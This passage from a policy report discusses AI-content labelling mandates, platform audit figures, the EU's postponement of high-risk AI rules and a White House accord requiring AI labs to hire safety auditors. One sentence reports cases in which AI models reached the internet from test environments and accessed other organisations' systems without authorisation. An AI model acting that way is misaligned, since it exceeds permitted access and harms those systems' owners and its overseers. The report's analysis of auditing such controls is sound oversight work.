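| Viewers notice and understand it | Platform, through its design | None in these audits | Results of an experiment with viewers |

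Next, officials would consider what each organisation must do, know and pay. Companies that offer AI generators need to know which formats platforms read. Platforms need software for every format, staff to update it and screen space for the label. They may also lose some engagement on labelled posts. The audits do not include the costs, so officials would have to collect them, preferably from both small and large platforms.

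The existing figures already show why adoption is a poor measure. Multiplying each platform's labelling rate in the controlled test by the share of its labels that were directly visible gives

Instagram: 14/17 × 0.60 = 49%

YouTube: 5/8 × 0.82 = 51%

Instagram was much better at recognising AI content, but the two platforms are about equal once label visibility is taken into account. These are rough estimates, because the controlled test was small and the visibility figures come from a different set of posts that included creators' own labels. They are still good enough to show that Instagram mainly needs to move its labels, while YouTube also needs to recognise more AI content.

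The most important missing figure is the share of files that reach platforms with a readable mark. Officials can make a first estimate by comparing the tests. Platforms labelled 61% of the controlled uploads but at most 33% of the deepfakes found in ordinary posts. If the software treated both alike, only about half of those deepfakes (0.33 ÷ 0.61) were as readable as the test files when they arrived. The estimate rests on 43 deepfakes, so the true share could be from about 30% to 77%.

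By that calculation, a platform that read every mark perfectly might still miss about half of the deepfakes. A duty to label 90% of all AI content would therefore be impossible to meet by reading marks alone, and platforms would have to rely on software that guesses from the picture itself. A duty to label 90% of the files that arrive with a valid mark would be demanding but realistic.

### Testing the rule and choosing the figures

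A trial should reproduce ordinary use. Over three months, testers could upload files from phones and laptops through normal accounts, after saving some and cropping others. They should not tell the platforms which accounts are theirs. They would also need to record which files still had a mark at upload, to separate marks lost on the user's device from failures on the platform.

Suppose the testers upload 400 marked files to each platform, 20 from each of 20 generators. For a platform whose true labelling rate is 90%, the standard error is

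√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 1.5 percentage points

A result below 87% would be unlikely to be bad luck if files failed independently, but failures come in groups. A platform that cannot read one generator's marks will miss all 20 of that generator's files and could still score 95% overall. The rule therefore needs a minimum for each generator as well as an overall rate.

A platform could also easily meet a required labelling rate by putting an AI label on everything. The testers should therefore upload genuine photographs too, and the law should limit how many receive a false label. As with software that flags dangerous users, a low error rate can still produce many mistakes. By the same arithmetic as in the Utah pilot, testers would need to upload about 3,000 genuine photographs and find no false labels to be confident that the error rate was below 0.1%.

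The assessment would lead officials to rewrite the draft.

| Draft wording | Problem | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must adopt a recognised standard | TikTok had joined the C2PA coalition but labelled only 7 of 11 files with manifests | Platforms must label a set share of test files that arrive with a valid mark |
| No requirement on formats | Generators and platforms used different parts of recognised standards | Generators must write, and platforms must read, every format on a public list |
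| Platforms must label AI content | Many labels appeared only in the description | The label must be visible without opening anything |
| No requirement on downloads | Platforms removed most marks from the files users downloaded | Downloaded copies must keep the original record or a signed replacement |

Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the full manifest, and that regulators, if they require visible marks, support one standard design that people everywhere would interpret the same way. They also advise raising legal expectations as methods that companies can use at scale become available.

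A law could do this by requiring a labelling rate of 75% at first, close to the combined result in the controlled test, and raising it to 90% after a year if the trial shows several platforms can reach it. Instagram's record of 11 out of 11 is encouraging but does not prove that 90% is achievable, since a platform with a true rate of 76% would get the same result about one time in 20. Both numbers are policy choices, and a legislature more worried about election deepfakes than about cost might choose higher ones.

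The same tests would show when the duty should fall on someone other than the platforms. If platforms reached 90% but most AI files still arrived without a readable mark, raising the platforms' target would achieve little. Legislators would then have to extend the duty to generators that add no marks, or to the makers of phones, browsers and editing software that remove them.

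## Whether a mandate should wait until organisations are ready

If a feasibility assessment shows that many organisations could not yet carry out a proposed duty, legislators have to decide whether to postpone it or impose it anyway and expect organisations to catch up. In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems because the supporting standards and institutions were late. Six American AI companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine.

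### The case for waiting

A company that cannot do what a law requires can usually still produce paperwork saying that it has. If a law requires a qualified person to check every automated rejection and nobody offers the training, managers can name an untrained clerk as the qualified person and file a signed form for each case. The forms cost money without protecting anyone, and they may do harm, because applicants and regulators who believe that someone is checking may take fewer precautions.

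Regulators are also reluctant to punish firms for breaking a rule that no firm can follow. If they do not enforce the first deadline, firms learn that they can ignore the duty, and may keep ignoring it even after they become able to comply.

Compliance burdens small firms most, because much of its cost does not depend on a firm's size. Suppose documentation and legal advice cost €200,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €2 million, but 0.002% for one with sales of €10 billion. An early mandate could therefore drive small firms out of the market even if their products are no more dangerous than those of the remaining firms.

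Young and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that policy drive the adoption of methods that are ready to implement, and raise expectations as research and usable methods improve. They also advise legislators to allow for differences in technical and operating conditions. With text, for example, signed metadata works only in some document types, such as PDFs, and paraphrasing can defeat every watermark. No company could comply with a law that required marks on text to be as durable as marks on images. Microsoft has an interest in lenient rules because it would have to follow them, but text is hard to mark regardless of that interest.

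### The case against waiting

Readiness is partly a choice. A company becomes ready by hiring staff, buying software and giving someone authority, and it has more reason to do so if a deadline is approaching. Certificate authorities adapted to Chrome's logging rule with little disruption once Google had set a date. Without a date, a company that prepares early pays costs that its competitors avoid, so postponing a mandate rewards the companies that prepared least.

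Firms also know more than officials about what compliance would involve, and they have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. If a feasibility test relies on their estimates, the firms in effect choose the timetable. American officials have overestimated the cost of rules more often than they have underestimated it, although partly because the rules led to less change than expected. Meanwhile, the harm continues to fall on people, such as job applicants, who have no say in the delay.

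A simple comparison shows how much a delay has to achieve. Suppose that a duty would give a share p₀ of its full protection if it began now, and p₁ if it began after *d* months. Over a period of *T* months, waiting gives more protection only if

p₁ × (T − d) > p₀ × T

For a 16-month delay and a five-year period, p₁ must be at least 36% higher than p₀. For example, a duty that would give 20% of its full protection now would have to give more than 27% after the delay. Waiting is clearly better if the immediate duty would produce only paperwork, because p₀ is then close to zero. Starting now looks better if firms learn by complying, because the protection from an early start would then grow as well. The comparison leaves out the cost of compliance, which officials would have to weigh separately.

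### Firms that cannot comply and firms that will not

The audits of AI labels led to a dispute about which of these arguments applies to the platforms. Brendan Quinn, managing director of the standards body IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will to prioritise it. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, said labelling takes coordination that platforms seem "either unwilling or unable to undertake". Meta, Pinterest and TikTok had told Indicator after its first audit that their labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, asked companies to name any genuine technical obstacles so that others could help solve them.

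Leibowicz's request is the most useful of these statements because outsiders can test a named obstacle, whereas "work in progress" is compatible with any rate of progress, including none. The platforms' forecast was partly right, since most of them had improved by March 2026. Instagram had not, but it did far better in September, so its poor result in March was not caused by a lasting technical limit. Outsiders still cannot tell whether its engineers had been working on the problem for a year or started after the bad publicity.

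Harris's phrase "unwilling or unable" also covers different reasons for not complying, which call for different rules. A firm may be unable to comply, may be able to but not have organised itself to do so, or may gain by not complying.

| Situation | Evidence for it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The firm cannot comply | No comparable firm manages it, even with money and good tools | Postpone or narrow that part of the duty, fund the missing method and tell the public about the gap |
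| The firm could comply but has not organised itself | Comparable firms manage it, and the failures also occur where they hurt the firm | Set a date, require a named manager and test the results regularly |
| The firm gains by not complying | The firm has the means, and its failures follow its financial interest | Set penalties larger than the gain, and use evidence that the firm does not control |

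Comparing firms that do the same job is often the quickest way to tell these situations apart. In September, Instagram labelled all 11 test files that had C2PA manifests, while TikTok and X labelled 7 each, so a large platform can read those manifests. A discussion forum with two engineers may not be able to, so the firms compared need to have similar resources.

In October 2025, Google and Meta regularly failed to recognise content from their own generators. Neither needed another company's cooperation to do so, so poor coordination across the industry cannot explain those failures. Either their own teams had not coordinated, or labelling was not a high priority, as Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Indicator.

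A regulator can also look at which mistakes a firm makes and how fast it corrects them. A disorganised platform would be expected both to miss AI images and to put false labels on genuine ones. If labelled posts attract less engagement, a platform that cares mainly about revenue may remove false labels within days but take months to add missing ones. Internal budgets and correction records would show this pattern much better than public statements.

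Finally, the regulator can remove the supposed obstacle, for example by giving every firm a free tool. If compliance then rises, the firms lacked the tool. A version of this test has already occurred in New York, where some employers paid for an audit of their hiring software and then declined to publish it, although posting the finished audit on a website presented no practical difficulty.

Delaying a mandate won't change the behaviour of a firm that gains by not complying, because its incentives will be the same next year. Suppose the firm saves €2 million a year by ignoring the mandate, the fine is €15 million, and the regulator catches one offender in ten each year. The expected fine is €1.5 million a year, so ignoring the mandate pays. Catching two in ten would raise the expected fine to €3 million and make compliance cheaper.

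A company can be in all three situations at once. A platform may be unable to recognise AI images that carry no mark, may have neglected to update the software that reads manifests, and may benefit from hiding labels in the description. Regulators should therefore assess each of a law's duties separately, instead of deciding whether a company as a whole is ready.

### The European Union's postponement

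The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing whether systems comply. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards help companies turn legal requirements into concrete processes. The lack of assessors is an even clearer obstacle, because a manufacturer that needs an outside body's approval cannot get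 it if its government has not designated such a body.

Civil society groups warned that the delay could substantially weaken AI governance at a pivotal time, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. The official reasons for the delay give these critics a good argument. Public authorities and standards bodies missed their own deadlines, but much of the burden will fall on the people whom high-risk systems assess.

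Some of the postponed duties also depend little on standards. Before any standard is published, an employer can choose a competent person to oversee a hiring tool and give that person authority to reject its recommendations. Legislators could have kept such duties on schedule and postponed only those that needed standards or assessors. However, the overseer relies on information from the tool's provider, whose own duties are postponed until the standards are ready, so a partial start would have given less protection than the full rules, but probably more than none.

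A delay can also have permanent effects. AlgeriaTech reports that systems already on the market when the rules begin need not comply unless someone substantially modifies them, so a hiring tool launched in early 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Many systems may lose this exemption because most software changes often, but the exemption gives companies a reason to put off major changes, including some that would make a system safer.

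The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 without an impact assessment, on the grounds that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". However, a shorter delay and a delay limited to certain duties were both real options. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It expected the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, because the proposal did not change the Act's scope or main requirements. This is unconvincing, because a rule that starts 16 months late does not protect the people whom a faulty system rejects in the meantime.

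The European Commission at first tied the start date to readiness. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and to products after 12 months. The current fixed dates would have been the latest possible start dates. According to AlgeriaTech, national governments preferred fixed dates, and the European Parliament's committees later agreed.

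Fixed dates let companies plan. The original plan could have brought protection sooner, but it also gave anyone who benefited from delay a reason to slow down the standards. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. The first postponement may make companies more likely to expect a second, because the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the stand-alone rules were due. By then, companies that had prepared for August had spent money that those gambling on a delay had saved. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* cautions that the extension does not materially reduce the work companies have to do.

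### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should have internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

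It also had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for building the technical controls | December 2026 |
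| Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to check compliance | January 2027 |

During January, then, an auditor may have no minimum standard to judge a company against. The auditor could still list the company's models and the controls on each, then test what the company already says about them. OpenAI, for example, says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which an auditor could time. The auditor could also check whether current controls would have prevented known failures, such as the four cases Anthropic has reported in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The January results would provide a baseline for judging later improvements.

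The auditor could also read the draft standards and point out any that nobody could measure. This is riskier, because an auditor who helps write a standard may later have to judge their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about evaluators reviewing controls they helped design, and about audits too narrow to cover major risks. The Accord does not define who may conduct an audit or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

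Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications. A technology auditor who might also benefit argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports them both on independence, since auditors whom the factories neither chose nor paid reported pollution more truthfully.

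The White House's wording adds some confusion about the auditor's job. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a commitment to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. An auditor who also did the daily monitoring would be part of those controls and so could not assess them independently.

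It still makes sense to hire auditors before the standards exist, because they need time to gain access and learn how the systems work. These six companies have the money and engineers to comply, so there is little reason to wait for them. The larger weakness is at the end of the process. The board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, before anyone has applied them, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Setting a deadline for the first audit report and publishing an account of what it covered would do more for safety than moving the hiring date.

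### Phased duties and duties on results

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A phased law makes the promise of further steps more credible by setting them in advance. Duties that firms can already carry out begin at once, and harder ones follow on fixed dates unless the regulator publishes evidence for a delay, so whoever wants more time has to justify it.

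Regulators can base each new target on what firms have achieved, not on what they say is possible. For example, next year's minimum labelling rate could be the rate the second-best platform reached this year. But with only four or five platforms, all of them might hold back to keep the target low, so the law should also set a minimum annual increase.

The number of people a system affects is a better guide than company size to which duties should begin first, because a small firm's hiring tool can rank a million applicants. Phasing by company size would help small firms, which already get simpler documentation and lower penalties under the Omnibus. Small firms with widely used systems could receive help instead of an exemption.

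A duty on results specifies what a firm must achieve but not how. This suits a field in which methods change quickly, and a firm cannot satisfy it with a policy document. The AI Act originally set such a duty for AI literacy, requiring companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The Omnibus now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. The official reason was that a strict duty would not suit every company and would burden small ones. The change is reasonable if nobody can say how much understanding is enough, but a company may now be able to comply by offering a course that teaches its staff very little.

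Results are a poor measure when the harm is rare, as in Utah's prescribing pilots, because a clean record is then weak evidence of safety. Regulators have to measure something more frequent, such as how often a monitor catches planted test cases.

### Safe harbours and shared tools

Legislators could offer a safe harbour, which is protection from penalties, to firms that report well before a deadline that they will miss it. To qualify, each firm would have to name the obstacle, give outsiders enough evidence to check it, and say when it expects to comply. This would give firms an incentive to do what Leibowicz requests. The protection should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if comparable firms overcome the obstacle, and it should not prevent injured people from claiming compensation.

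The United States has used firmer language. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such a threat works if companies expect the government to discover incidents anyway. Otherwise it may discourage reports, as fear of blame does in hospitals. Penalties should therefore be much lower for a company that reports a problem early than for one that hides it.

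Public funding is the most direct help for firms that cannot comply alone. If 1,000 small firms would each spend €20,000 on software to read provenance metadata, a shared program that cost €2 million would save €18 million overall. Governments could also pay for test files, for checkers that flag conflicting licences, and for small firms' engineers to help write standards. The main danger is that an error in a shared tool would affect every firm that used it, so the budget has to cover maintenance and independent testing. Once a reliable tool is free, a large platform that does not read the metadata can no longer blame a lack of software.
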